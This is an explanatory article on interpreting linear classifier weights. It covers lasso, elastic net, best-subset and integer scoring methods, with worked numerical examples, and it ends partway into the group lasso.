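# Sparse and structured penalties for interpretable linear classifiers: when selected features show what a model relies on

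## Linear classifiers, their weights, and what a reader may ask of them

A linear classifier is a rule that assigns an input to one of two classes by adding up measured quantities, each multiplied by a fixed number. The quantities are called features, and might be word counts in a document or the activity of genes in a tissue sample. The number that multiplies a feature is its weight, and the class that the rule predicts is the label. Because a single number describes each feature's part in the result, people often choose linear classifiers when someone has to inspect the rule as well as apply it. Some training methods push most of the weights to zero, or into connected blocks, so that the rule is short enough to read. Researchers disagree about what a reader can then conclude, partly because they use the same weights to answer different questions.

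### The score and how training sets it

For an input with features x₁ to xₚ, the classifier computes a score

s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ + b,

where b, the intercept, shifts every score by the same amount. A decision threshold turns the score into a class. Usually the threshold is zero, and the classifier predicts the positive class for any score above it. Take an invented rule for a lung disease, with the score 0.05 × age in years + 0.8 × smoker − 3.2, where "smoker" is 1 or 0. A 60-year-old smoker scores 3.0 + 0.8 − 3.2 = 0.6, which is above the threshold. A non-smoker of the same age scores −0.2.

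Logistic regression, a very common way to find the weights, also converts the score s into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The smoker's score of 0.6 corresponds to a 65% chance of disease. Training searches for the weights with the smallest loss, which measures how badly the scores fit the known labels of the training examples. If y is +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, the logistic loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−ys)). For a positive example, the loss is 0.13 at a score of 2, 0.69 at a score of 0 and 2.13 at a score of −2, so confident mistakes produce large losses.

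Loss alone is a poor guide when features outnumber examples. Dubois, Hadj-Selem and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive support recovery with TV-Elastic Net penalty and logistic regression*, trained classifiers to tell Alzheimer's patients from healthy people by their MRI scans. They had 311,341 features, one for each voxel (a small cube of the brain image), and 132 scans to learn from. With that many adjustable numbers, endlessly many weight vectors can separate the training scans perfectly, and plenty of them would do badly on a new patient. Practitioners therefore add a penalty, a term that makes some weight vectors more costly than others, and minimise

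average loss + λ × penalty(w).

The penalty strength λ sets how much the penalty matters relative to the fit to the data. At λ = 0, only the fit matters. The trained weights therefore depend on the analyst's choice of penalty as well as on the data.

To judge the result, researchers hold back test data, which are examples not used in training. Dubois and colleagues held back 138 scans. Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation within the training data. For each candidate λ, they split the data into, say, five parts, train on four, measure the error on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used once for checking. They then choose the λ with the lowest average error. Because this procedure considers only prediction error, the chosen λ may not give the most readable weights.

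Correlation between features causes many of the problems discussed later. Two features are correlated when they tend to rise and fall together, or when one tends to rise as the other falls. The correlation coefficient measures this on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation.

### Units come before comparisons

In the invented rule, smoking has a weight of 0.8 and age in years has a weight of 0.05, so smoking looks sixteen times as important. If we record age in decades instead, its weight becomes 0.5 and smoking looks only 1.6 times as important, even though every patient's score stays the same.

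The usual remedy is to standardise the features before training, by subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation, the typical distance of its values from that average. One unit of any feature then equals one standard deviation. An analyst can instead rescale after training by multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation. If ages in the sample have a standard deviation of 12 years and a fifth of the patients smoke (a standard deviation of 0.4), the rescaled weights are 0.6 for age and 0.32 for smoking. Age now has the larger weight, whereas smoking had the larger one before rescaling.

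The same reversal occurs in real data. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a tutorial from the software library scikit-learn, predicts the logarithm of hourly wages for 534 American workers surveyed in 1985. The target is a number rather than a class, but the weighted sum is the same. The raw weight for union membership is 0.117 in size, against 0.035 for a year of work experience. But experience varies by about 12 years from worker to worker, and after rescaling, its weight is much larger than the one for union membership.

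Standardising features also matters for training. A penalty on the size of the weights falls more heavily on a feature measured in decades than on the same feature measured in months, because its weight is larger. But standardised weights depend on the sample used to compute the standard deviation. In a clinic where all the patients are between 60 and 65, the standardised weight on age would shrink even though the classifier's rule stayed the same.

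### Three questions about the same weights

Someone who looks at a list of weights may want to know any of the following:

- **The model question.** Which inputs change the model's output when someone edits them one at a time?
- **The data question.** Which features carry information about the label?
- **The causal question.** Which features, if somebody changed them in the world, would change the label?

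Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (*Null importance*, 2026) make such distinctions exact by defining when a feature is irrelevant in each sense. The definition for the model question uses no data. Feature j is irrelevant to the prediction function f if there is a function g of the remaining features x₋ⱼ such that f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ) for every x.

The weights of a linear model fully determine how its score responds to changes in the features. Raising feature j by δ changes the score by wⱼδ, whatever the values of the other features, and the effects of several edits add up. The probability always moves in the same direction as the score, but the size of the change depends on the starting probability. A small edit changes it by about wⱼδ/4 when the model is at 50%, and by much less near 0% or 100%.

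This holds for 300,000 weights as well as for two. A weight map shows each weight at the place its feature comes from. With one common penalty, Dubois and colleagues obtained dense weight maps, in which practically every voxel had a non-zero weight, and judged them hard to interpret in terms of anatomy. Such a map describes the model completely, but a reader who spent one second on each weight would need more than 80 hours to read it and could not keep all the weights in mind.

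Some people, such as an applicant whom a bank has refused a loan, need to know only what the model responds to. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, simulated this case with a logistic regression on records from a peer-to-peer lending site. For each applicant, they ranked the features in two ways, then set them to their average values one after another in ranked order. One ranking used the size of wⱼ(xⱼ − average of xⱼ), which comes directly from the weights, and the other spread credit over correlated features. Changing the features in the order given by the weights lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. The experiment did not test whether the applicants would really have defaulted less often, which is a causal question.

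### Information about the label, alone and given the rest

In the data, a feature can be associated with the label in two ways, and confusing them is probably the most common way to misread a weight. The association is marginal if knowing the feature alone helps to predict the label, and conditional if knowing it still helps once the other features are known.

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor with several biomarkers for a disease. The doctor may ask which biomarkers are associated with the disease at all, which is the marginal question. The conditional question is whether the laboratory must measure a given biomarker to get the best possible prediction when it already measures all the others.

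Neither kind of association implies the other. Let one feature determine the label and let a second be a noisy copy of the first. The copy predicts the label quite well by itself and adds nothing once the original is known. For the reverse case, Ewald and colleagues use two independent coin flips and a label that is 1 when the coins differ. Each coin alone is useless, and together they fix the label. (No linear score can express that rule, so a linear classifier would miss it altogether.)

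A weight belongs on the conditional side: it gives the change in the score per unit of one feature with the other features in the model held fixed. Add or remove a feature and the remaining weights generally move, while each feature's correlation with the label stays where it was. The arithmetic is simplest for two standardised features and a squared-error loss without a penalty. If the features correlate with the label at c₁ and c₂, and with each other at r, the weight on the first is

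w₁ = (c₁ − r·c₂)/(1 − r²),

for a label on the same standardised scale. With c₁ = 0.3, c₂ = 0.5 and r = 0.8, this gives w₁ = −0.28. The feature rises with the label and still gets a negative weight, because most of what it has in common with the label is already in the other feature. Even at c₁ = 0 the weight is not zero, so a feature with no link to the label (a suppressor) can receive one.

The wage data contain an example. Wages rise with age when the two are plotted alone, but age has a weight of −0.031 in the first model that scikit-learn fits. That weight describes a comparison between people of different ages who have the same schooling and experience. The survey includes hardly any such people, because its figure for experience is almost exactly age minus years of schooling minus six. The negative weight is therefore weak evidence that age lowers pay. In repeated fits on different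 portions of the data, age sometimes had the negative weight and experience the positive one, and sometimes the reverse. A larger λ, chosen by cross-validation, made both weights positive and left the predictions about as good.

The model question and the data question can also have opposite answers. Raskutti and colleagues consider two identical features, x₁ and x₂, and the model f = ½x₁ + ½x₂. Editing either feature changes the output, so both matter to the model. But given one feature, the other adds no information, so neither has a conditional association with the label. A model that used x₂ alone would make the same predictions on all data where the two features are identical, but x₁ would not matter to it.

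An attribution method can give credit to a feature that the model does not use. Chen and colleagues used health records to train a linear model of five-year mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, deliberately leaving out body mass index (BMI). Changing BMI therefore cannot change the model's output. But BMI correlates with features that the model does use, so knowing it helps to predict the output, and an attribution method that takes correlations into account gave it a share of the credit.

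What a reader needs to know about a classifier depends on its use. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, contrast a brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient with surgical planning. The interface only has to decode the patient's intention accurately, whatever its weights look like. But a surgeon deciding where to cut could remove the wrong tissue if they assumed that large weights mark the sites of a brain function.

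### Why a weight is not a causal effect

The causal question is about interventions. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, do(Xⱼ = a) means setting feature j to the value a from outside, rather than observing that it has this value. Feature j is causally irrelevant if the label has the same distribution under do(Xⱼ = a) for every a.

A non-zero weight does not establish a causal effect. Schooling has a positive weight in the wage model, but able people may both stay in school longer and earn more at any level of schooling. If so, the weight exaggerates what a subsidy for university degrees would achieve, as scikit-learn notes. In the Alzheimer's scans, causation runs from the disease to the feature, since the disease shrinks the brain tissue that the classifier measures. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that manipulating suppressors can change the model's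 output but has no effect on the real-world target.

A weight of zero doesn't prove that a feature has no effect either. Suppose a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure. In a model that includes blood pressure, the drug adds nothing to the prediction and can have a weight of zero, although stopping it would cause strokes. Raskutti and colleagues prove that marginal association and causal effect coincide when an experimenter assigns the feature's values at random, but few of the datasets used for sparse classifiers come from such experiments. For brain recordings, *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) bases the permissible conclusions on whether the experiment is built around a stimulus or a response and whether the model predicts brain states or decodes them.

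Causal readings are still common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that published applied papers make claims such as one feature being "more important" than another "for the underlying phenomenon", which no standard attribution method supports without strong extra assumptions. Anyone drawing a causal conclusion needs a causal model and a separate argument for it.

### Where the problem arises, and four responses

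In several fields, the full list of a linear classifier's weights is too long to read. Biologists want a small panel of genes that predicts a patient's response to a drug, and doctors want a risk score they can check by hand. Brain imaging researchers also need the weights to make sense as a map of the brain. More recently, researchers have trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the activations inside neural networks, hoping to learn what a network represents. People have proposed four ways to deal with the length of these lists.

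One view is that a penalty that leaves only a few non-zero weights makes the rule readable as it stands. Another is that the penalty should reflect how the features are related, so that neighbouring voxels or genes in the same group enter the model together. Haufe and colleagues hold a third view, that even a short list of weights misleads about the data until the analyst converts it into a pattern, a vector that shows how strongly the extracted signal appears in each feature. The last view is that analysts should accept a selected feature only if it is still selected repeatedly when the data change a little, or if the method limits the share of false selections.

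## The view that a rule with few features can be read directly

The most direct way to shorten a list of 300,000 weights is to train a classifier with only five non-zero weights. If a feature's weight is zero, the model does not rely on it, because changing that feature cannot change the output. The five non-zero weights therefore identify every feature that can change the score, and people can check such a rule by hand, contest it and audit it.

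### What people can do with a short rule

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a rule for sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. A patient gets 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a BMI of at least 30, 2 more for a BMI of at least 40, and −6 for being female. A total above 1 means that the patient may need a test at a clinic. A 65-year-old woman with high blood pressure and a BMI of 32 scores 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4. Her doctor can see without a computer that if her blood pressure were normal, she would score 0 and screen negative. If the clinic has recorded her age wrongly, she can point that out.

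Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, contrasts such rules with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, which people type in from a survey. Rudin points out that if they mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all surveys will contain an error. (If errors are independent, the figure is 73% for 130 entries and 5% for five.) COMPAS also leaves out how serious the current charge is. A judge with a short list of features would notice this omission and could allow for it, but Rudin suspects that many judges who receive only the COMPAS score don't know about it.

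The usual alternative is to keep the complicated model and explain it with a simpler one that imitates its predictions. Rudin objects that the imitation can predict well and still use different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had a weight in it, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. But race correlates with both, and COMPAS does not seem to be linear in them, so the linear model could give race a weight even if COMPAS doesn't use it. Outsiders cannot check this while the formula is secret. A sparse linear rule needs no such approximation, because its own weights show how it computes its predictions.

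### How the L1 penalty produces exact zeros

Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, set out to combine the strengths of two older methods. Ridge regression, which uses the L2 penalty, is stable but leaves every weight non-zero. Subset selection keeps some features and drops the rest, which makes the result easy to interpret, but a small change in the data can produce a very different selection. Tibshirani's lasso limits the sum of the absolute weights. This is equivalent to minimising

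average loss + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₚ|),

where a larger λ corresponds to a tighter limit. Tibshirani developed the method for predicting numbers, and in the same paper applied it to logistic regression.

To see where the zeros come from, take a feature whose weight is zero and ask whether a small change ε in that weight would pay. The loss changes by about gⱼε, where gⱼ, the gradient, is the slope of the average loss as wⱼ changes. The penalty rises by λ|ε| whichever way the weight moves. The change pays only if gⱼ is larger than λ in size, so the best weights satisfy two conditions:

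- if wⱼ = 0, then |gⱼ| ≤ λ;
- if wⱼ ≠ 0, then |gⱼ| = λ, and a larger |wⱼ| would reduce the loss.

In logistic regression, gⱼ is the average of (p − t)xⱼ over the training examples, where p is the predicted probability and t is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. It is large when the feature rises and falls with the errors that the model still makes. A zero weight therefore means that, given the other weights, the feature follows the remaining errors too weakly to offset the penalty of λ per unit of weight. The feature may still be related to the label.

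An L2 penalty, by contrast, hardly ever produces weights that are exactly zero. The penalty (λ/2)(w₁² + … + wₚ²) has slope λwⱼ with respect to wⱼ, which is zero when the weight is zero, so even a tiny gradient of the loss moves the weight away from zero.

The arithmetic is simplest for standardised, uncorrelated features and a squared-error loss. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (Fan and Lv, 2009) shows that the problem then splits into a separate one for each weight. Each weight w minimises ½(z − w)² plus the penalty on w, where z is the weight without a penalty. Under L1, the solution moves z towards zero by λ and stops at zero, which statisticians call soft thresholding. Under L2, it is z/(1 + λ).

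Suppose the unpenalised weights are (2.0, 0.6, −0.3) and λ = 0.5. The L1 penalty reduces the size of each weight by 0.5, stopping at zero, and gives (1.5, 0.1, 0). The L2 penalty divides each weight by 1.5 and gives about (1.33, 0.4, −0.2). L1 drops the third feature because the gradient of the loss with respect to its weight has size 0.3 at zero, which is less than λ. L1 only just keeps the second feature, whose share of the objective is 0.175 at a weight of 0.1 and 0.180 at zero.

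Tibshirani also gives a geometric explanation. With two weights, the points where |w₁| + |w₂| is at most t form a square standing on one corner, and all four corners lie on the axes, where one weight is zero. The loss is lowest at the unpenalised weights and rises with distance from them. The lasso solution is the point of the square where the loss is lowest, and this is often a corner. For unpenalised weights of (2.0, 0.6) and t = 1, the solution is the corner (1, 0). Ridge regression instead limits the weights to a disc, w₁² + w₂² ≤ 1. A disc has no corners, and the ridge solution for the same unpenalised weights is about (0.96, 0.29), with both weights non-zero.

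### The path of solutions as the penalty weakens

Analysts usually examine a range of λ values, starting with one so large that every weight is zero and lowering it step by step. In the example above, the first weight leaves zero when λ falls below 2.0, the next at 0.6 and the last at 0.3. Each then grows linearly to its unpenalised value at λ = 0. With correlated features and a squared-error loss, each weight's path still consists of straight segments, but the slopes can change whenever a feature enters or leaves the model. Software can therefore compute the whole path by solving only for the points where the slopes change and connecting them with straight lines.

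*Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (Hesterberg, Choi and colleagues, 2008) plots how the weights of ten features change as the penalty is relaxed, in a model that predicts how far the disease progresses within a year for 442 diabetes patients. Under L2, all ten weights become non-zero as soon as the penalty is finite. Under L1, they become non-zero one at a time, with BMI and one blood measurement first. An analyst can therefore read off a two-feature rule, a three-feature rule and so on, and see how the weights change from one to the next.

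The same plot shows that the order in which features enter can mislead if read as a ranking. Two of the blood measurements, which have a correlation of 0.90, enter late. Their weights then grow quickly in opposite directions, so they largely cancel out and hardly affect the predictions. The weight of another blood measurement starts moving in the opposite direction when a correlated feature enters, and eventually changes sign. Each point on the path correctly describes a different model, and a feature can have a positive weight in one model and a negative weight in another.

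### The remaining weights are too small

The L1 penalty also shrinks the weights it keeps. In the worked example, the largest weight falls from 2.0 to 1.5, even though its inclusion was never in doubt. Hesterberg and colleagues note that L2 pulls on a weight in proportion to its size, whereas L1 pulls equally on all non-zero weights. The lasso therefore underestimates even large weights by roughly λ, as Fan and Lv point out. The weight of 1.5 reflects the penalty as well as the strength of the feature's link to the label.

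Two methods can select the same features but give them different weights. Tibshirani used data on men awaiting prostate surgery to predict the level of a blood marker, prostate-specific antigen, from eight clinical measures. The lasso and best subset selection kept the same three: cancer volume, prostate weight and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. Compared with the model that used all eight measures, the lasso gave these three smaller weights, while subset selection tended to give them larger ones.

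Shrinkage can also lengthen the list of selected features. A large λ shrinks the useful weights too much and makes predictions worse, so cross-validation often chooses a λ too small to remove all the useless features. This is how Fan and Lv explain the lasso's tendency to select too many. In one of Tibshirani's simulations, each dataset had 20 examples and eight features, three of which had non-zero true weights. With λ chosen by a variant of cross-validation, the lasso included all three in 95.5% of the datasets but selected exactly those three in only 2.5%.

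A simple remedy is to choose the features with the lasso and then refit the model on them without a penalty. In the worked example this restores the weights 2.0 and 0.6. However, the analyst has used the same data to choose the features and to estimate their weights, so ordinary standard errors do not apply, even though the weights look like those of an ordinary regression. Hesterberg and colleagues give the extreme case of an analyst who tries ten features unrelated to the outcome and keeps the one that fits best. A standard test that assumes this feature was fixed in advance will give a significant result at the 5% level about 40% of the time.

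The adaptive lasso, which the statistician Hui Zou proposed in 2006, instead gives each weight its own penalty. The analyst first obtains preliminary weights w̃ⱼ, for example by training without a penalty, and then minimises

average loss + λ(|w₁|/|w̃₁|^γ + … + |wₚ|/|w̃ₚ|^γ),

where γ is a positive number, often 1. Features with large preliminary weights now have a small penalty. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.2, the penalty in the example takes 0.1 off the weight of 2.0 and 0.33 off the weight of 0.6, and it removes the third feature.

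| Method | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.0 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| L2, λ = 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| L1, λ = 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| L1, λ = 0.5, then refitting | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Adaptive lasso, λ = 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.27 | 0 |

The adaptive lasso depends on its preliminary weights. When features outnumber examples, training without a penalty has no unique solution, so Fan and Lv recommend starting from the ordinary lasso. But a preliminary weight of zero makes that feature's penalty infinite, so the adaptive lasso can never select a feature that the ordinary lasso missed. Fan and Lv prefer penalties that level off, such as SCAD, which stops shrinking a weight once it is larger than about 3.7λ. These penalties can still select a missed feature, but the optimisation is harder because the objective can have several local minima.

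### Limiting the number of features directly

An analyst who wants a rule with five features can use best subset selection and limit the number of features to five. The method looks for the weights with the lowest loss among all those with at most k non-zero entries. People often call this an L0 penalty or constraint because it counts non-zero weights and ignores their size, so it doesn't shrink them. In the worked example, k = 2 gives the weights (2.0, 0.6, 0) directly.

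Finding the best small set of features is computationally hard. There are about 75 million ways to choose five features from 100, and no known method is fast in every case. Tibshirani wrote in 1996 that statisticians generally considered best subset selection impractical beyond 30 features. Subset selection is also unstable because it either keeps a feature or drops it entirely. In the simulation with three true features out of eight, it found exactly the right three in 24% of the datasets, far more often than the lasso, but missed at least one in 46.5%.

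Scoring systems such as the sleep apnoea rule also require whole-number weights. Rudin writes the task as minimising

average logistic loss + λ × (number of non-zero weights),

with every weight an integer between −10 and 10. Here λ has a plain meaning: it is the reduction in loss that a feature must bring to earn a place. RiskSLIM, an algorithm by Berk Ustun and Rudin, solves this problem exactly. According to Rudin and colleagues, it can handle thousands of examples and tens of features within an hour. Intensive care units use one of its products, the 2HELPS2B score, in treatment decisions about critically ill patients.

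Training with the lasso and then rounding the weights can lose information about the features. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a lasso solution that begins (1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23, 0.15). Rounding turns this into (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), which removes the difference between 1.45 and 0.83 and drops features that may matter in combination. The weights were also too small before rounding, because the lasso needs a heavy L1 penalty to produce a very short list, and that penalty shrinks the weights that remain.

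FasterRisk avoids the L1 penalty. It builds a set of k features one at a time, keeping the ten best candidate sets at each size, and then collects other sets with nearly as low a loss. Finally, it tries different multipliers for each set before rounding the weights to integers, so that weights of 0.4 and 0.8, for example, can become 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1. A table converts the total score into a probability. The search takes minutes, but it may miss the best set.

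Scoring systems usually replace continuous features with yes-or-no questions such as "aged 60 or over?". This simplifies the arithmetic and lets the score vary nonlinearly with the original feature. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, doubts that a linear effect of age is appropriate in any criminal justice or healthcare model. The risk of reoffending, for instance, should fall with age and then level off. Several thresholds can approximate that curve, but each adds a line to the score, so a five-line score may use only three or four underlying measurements.

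### Short reasons for single decisions

A rejected loan applicant may not care how long the whole rule is. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, whose number includes Rudin, argue that what matters to such a person is the number of features needed to explain one decision. They measure this with the sparse explanation value (SEV), which compares the person with a reference, such as someone with average or typical values on every feature, whom the model must place in the opposite class. The measure has two main versions:

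- SEV− is the smallest number of the person's features that one must reset to the reference values to reverse the decision.
- SEV+ is the smallest number of the reference's features that one must change to the person's values to produce the person's decision.

For a linear classifier, both are easy to compute. Feature j contributes wⱼ(xⱼ − rⱼ) to the gap between the person's score and the reference score, where rⱼ is the reference value. SEV− is the number of features that must be reset to change the decision, taking the largest contributions first.

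In the sleep apnoea example, the reference is a man under 60 with normal blood pressure and a BMI below 30, who scores 0. The 65-year-old woman from earlier scores 4, and resetting either her age or her blood pressure to the reference value brings her to 0, so her SEV− is 1. A man with the same age, blood pressure and BMI scores 10. Resetting his age and blood pressure still leaves 2 points, which is above the threshold, so he needs three changes and his SEV− is 3. His SEV+ is only 1, because being over 60 is enough by itself to make the reference man screen positive. Both values are correct, but SEV− counts the changes needed to reverse his positive result, while SEV+ counts those needed to make the reference man positive.

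Sun and colleagues found that a few features are often enough to explain a dense model's decision. On a German dataset of credit applicants, logistic regression with an L2 penalty used up to all 20 features, yet its average SEV− was 1.74, compared with 1.29 with an L1 penalty. On an income dataset, L1 set 88% of the weights to zero and L2 hardly any, but the average SEV+ was 1.95 for L1 and 2.30 for L2. Sun and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that favours decisions a single feature can explain. The resulting linear models had no zero weights, and every positive decision had an SEV+ of 1.

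So a person can get a short and correct reason from a long rule. But the reason covers only one decision, and an auditor who wants to know everything the model responds to must still go through all the weights. The reasons are also not always short. On one home-loan dataset, a model made of decision trees had an average SEV− of about 4. The reasons may also be useless to the person who receives them. When Sun and colleagues ruled out age and gender as reasons in a linear model of reoffending, they found that for 34% of the positive decisions, no combination of the other features could reverse the decision. Retraining brought this down to about 3%, but they warn that leaving features out of the explanations can hide a bias in the model.

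### What holders of this view claim, and what they leave open

The claim is strong and correct on the model question, but narrower than it may sound. A rule with no weight on race does not respond to race, but its scores can still differ between racial groups because age and criminal history differ between those groups. Similarly, one could use BMI to partly predict the output of the mortality model that left BMI out. An audit for unequal results therefore has to examine a rule's scores as well as its weights.

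Rudin and colleagues also distinguish interpretability from sparsity. A short list of features helps only if each one means something to the reader. A rule that classified photographs by a handful of pixels would be sparse, but a person would learn almost nothing from it. Even with meaningful features, a rule can be too simple for people to accept. For loan decisions, Rudin and colleagues suggest combining several small models, such as one for credit history and another for past defaults.

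Rudin explicitly does not claim that the features in an interpretable model cause the outcome. Past crimes help predict future ones without causing them, and a model that uses them can be perfectly interpretable. For causal questions, Rudin recommends other methods, such as comparing people who are almost identical except in the feature of interest.

People who hold this view disagree most about whether the selected features also show what matters in the data. Tibshirani wanted the lasso to find "a smaller subset that exhibits the strongest effects", and Fan and Lv hope that selecting tens of genes will help biologists understand a disease. Both hopes depend on conditions under which the method selects the right features, and the choice between near-duplicate features is arbitrary. Rudin expects a single model to reveal less about the data, because many different models often predict about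 equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, told Breiman that all of his models with 27 to 36 features performed the same on test data.

Rudin sees this abundance as an advantage. If many good models exist, some are probably simple, and experts can choose one that makes sense to them. A small change in the data may then lead to a completely different model, which Rudin does not regard as necessarily bad. This is reasonable if the aim is a usable rule. But when many good models exist, a feature's absence from the chosen rule is weak evidence that the feature carries no information about the label.

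Liu and colleagues give an example of two rules that FasterRisk learned from the same data on breast lesions. Both give 4 points for an irregular shape, −5 for a well-defined ("circumscribed") margin, 2 for a spiky ("spiculated") margin and 3 for being 60 or older. They differ only in the fifth line, which is −2 for an oval shape in the first rule and 1 for being 45 or older in the second. An oval shape therefore changes the score only in the first rule. Accuracy gives little reason to prefer either rule. For a randomly chosen pair of malignant and benign lesions from the test data, the first rule gives the malignant one the higher score about 85.3% of the time, and the second about 85.9%. For a 50-year-old with an oval lesion whose margin is neither circumscribed nor spiculated, the estimated risk of cancer is 23% under one rule and 35% under the other.

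## The view that the penalty should reflect how features are related

When features are correlated, the L1 penalty often leaves a choice as arbitrary as the one between the two breast lesion rules. In the extreme case, two features are identical, perhaps because a laboratory entered one measurement twice. Their weights w₁ and w₂ then affect the score only through their sum, c. If c is positive, every split into non-negative weights, such as (c, 0), (0, c) or (c/2, c/2), gives the same predictions and the same L1 penalty, w₁ + w₂ = c. Someone who sees only the solution (c, 0) may conclude that the second measurement is useless. The L2 penalty, w₁² + w₂², favors an equal split. It is c² if one feature has all the weight and reaches its minimum, c²/2, only when each has half.

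In *Stability and the elastic net*, Breheny works through a dataset of two examples, with target values 1 and −1 and two identical features that take the same values as the target. For any λ below 1, every pair of non-negative weights that adds up to 1 − λ is an equally good lasso solution. If software adjusts one weight at a time, the solution it returns depends on the order of the columns in the data.

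Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, observed that the lasso tends to keep just one feature from a highly correlated group, more or less arbitrarily. When features outnumber examples, the lasso also cannot select more features than there are examples, which is a severe limit for a study with thousands of genes and fewer than 100 tissue samples. Genes in the same biological pathway are often correlated, and Zou and Hastie wanted a method that would select the whole group once it had selected one member. People who hold this view want the choice among related features to depend on a penalty that reflects what the analyst knows or assumes about them, for example that two voxels are neighbours.

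### The elastic net shares weight among correlated features

Zou and Hastie's elastic net combines the two penalties and minimises

average loss + λ₁(|w₁| + … + |wₚ|) + (λ₂/2)(w₁² + … + wₚ²).

For uncorrelated features and a squared-error loss, each weight is the lasso weight divided by 1 + λ₂. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.5, the unpenalised weights (2.0, 0.6, −0.3) from the earlier example become (1.0, 0.07, 0). Both parts of the penalty shrink the weights, so Zou and Hastie multiply the result by 1 + λ₂ to undo some of the shrinkage. They call the version without this correction the naive elastic net.

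The L2 part matters more when features are correlated. Take again two standardised features that correlate with the label at c₁ = 0.3 and c₂ = 0.5, and with each other at r = 0.8. With half the average squared error as the loss, the weights are as follows (without the correction):

| Penalty | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.28 | 0.72 |
| L1, λ₁ = 0.1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| L2, λ₂ = 1 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
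| Elastic net, λ₁ = 0.1, λ₂ = 1 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

The L1 penalty drops the first feature, but the elastic net keeps both with small positive weights. When both weights are positive, w₁ − w₂ = (c₁ − c₂)/(1 − r + λ₂). If λ₂ = 0, the denominator approaches zero as the features become more alike, so a small chance difference between c₁ and c₂ can produce a large difference between the weights. A positive λ₂ prevents this by keeping the denominator away from zero.

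Zou and Hastie proved a general limit on the difference, for any number of features. The proof takes three steps. If two non-zero weights have the same sign, the L1 part pulls equally on both and cancels out of the conditions for the best solution, which leaves

λ₂(wᵢ − wⱼ) = average of (xᵢ − xⱼ) × (prediction error).

For standardised features with correlation ρ, the average square of xᵢ − xⱼ is 2(1 − ρ). The average squared error cannot exceed the average square of the target itself, because setting all weights to zero was an option. Together these facts give

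|wᵢ − wⱼ| ≤ s × √(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂,

where s is the standard deviation of the target. This is the form in which Breheny states the result, and Zou and Hastie scale the quantities differently. The theorem assumes a squared-error loss, standardised features, a target with an average of zero, the naive elastic net and two weights of the same sign. Zhou (2013), in *On grouping effect of elastic net*, showed that the same bound holds when the signs differ. The three steps also work for logistic regression, where the error is the difference between the label (0 or 1) and the predicted probability and so never exceeds 1 in size.

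The bound is useful only if λ₂ is large enough. For s = 1 and λ₂ = 1, two features with a correlation of 0.99 can differ in weight by at most 0.14. At λ₂ = 0.1 the limit is 1.4, so one could have a large weight and the other none.

Sharing the weight also changes what the weight means. Zou and Hastie showed that the corrected elastic net is equivalent to a lasso in which every correlation between features has been divided by 1 + λ₂. At λ₂ = 1, the two features above get the weights the lasso would give them if their correlation were 0.4 instead of 0.8. As λ₂ grows, the correlations between features have less effect, and each weight approaches the feature's own correlation with the label, reduced by the L1 threshold. An elastic-net weight therefore falls between the answer to the conditional question and the answer to the marginal one, and λ₂ determines where. A small positive weight like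 the 0.02 in the table is weak evidence that the feature adds anything once the other is known.

Whether correlated features should share weight depends on the subject. Breheny considers sharing reasonable for genes that work together, but points out that two neighbouring genetic variants can be strongly correlated because people inherit them together, even when one is harmless and the other very damaging. The elastic net would divide the weight between them, which Breheny defends as a compromise because it is often impossible to tell from the data which variant does the damage.

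Breheny also simulated datasets with 50 examples and 100 features, where five features had a true weight of 0.5 and the rest had a true weight of zero. When features were strongly correlated only within blocks of five, and the five useful features formed one block, the elastic net estimated the weights much more accurately than the lasso. Its advantage was smaller when all 100 features were equally correlated, so correlation could not be used to tell which features belonged together. When the features were almost uncorrelated, the lasso was often better.

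### Penalties for named groups and neighbours

The elastic net responds to whatever correlations the data contain. Other structured penalties require the analyst to specify the relations in advance. The group lasso takes a list of groups, such as the genes in each pathway, and adds up one term per group:

λ × (sum over groups of √(sum of squared weights in the group)).

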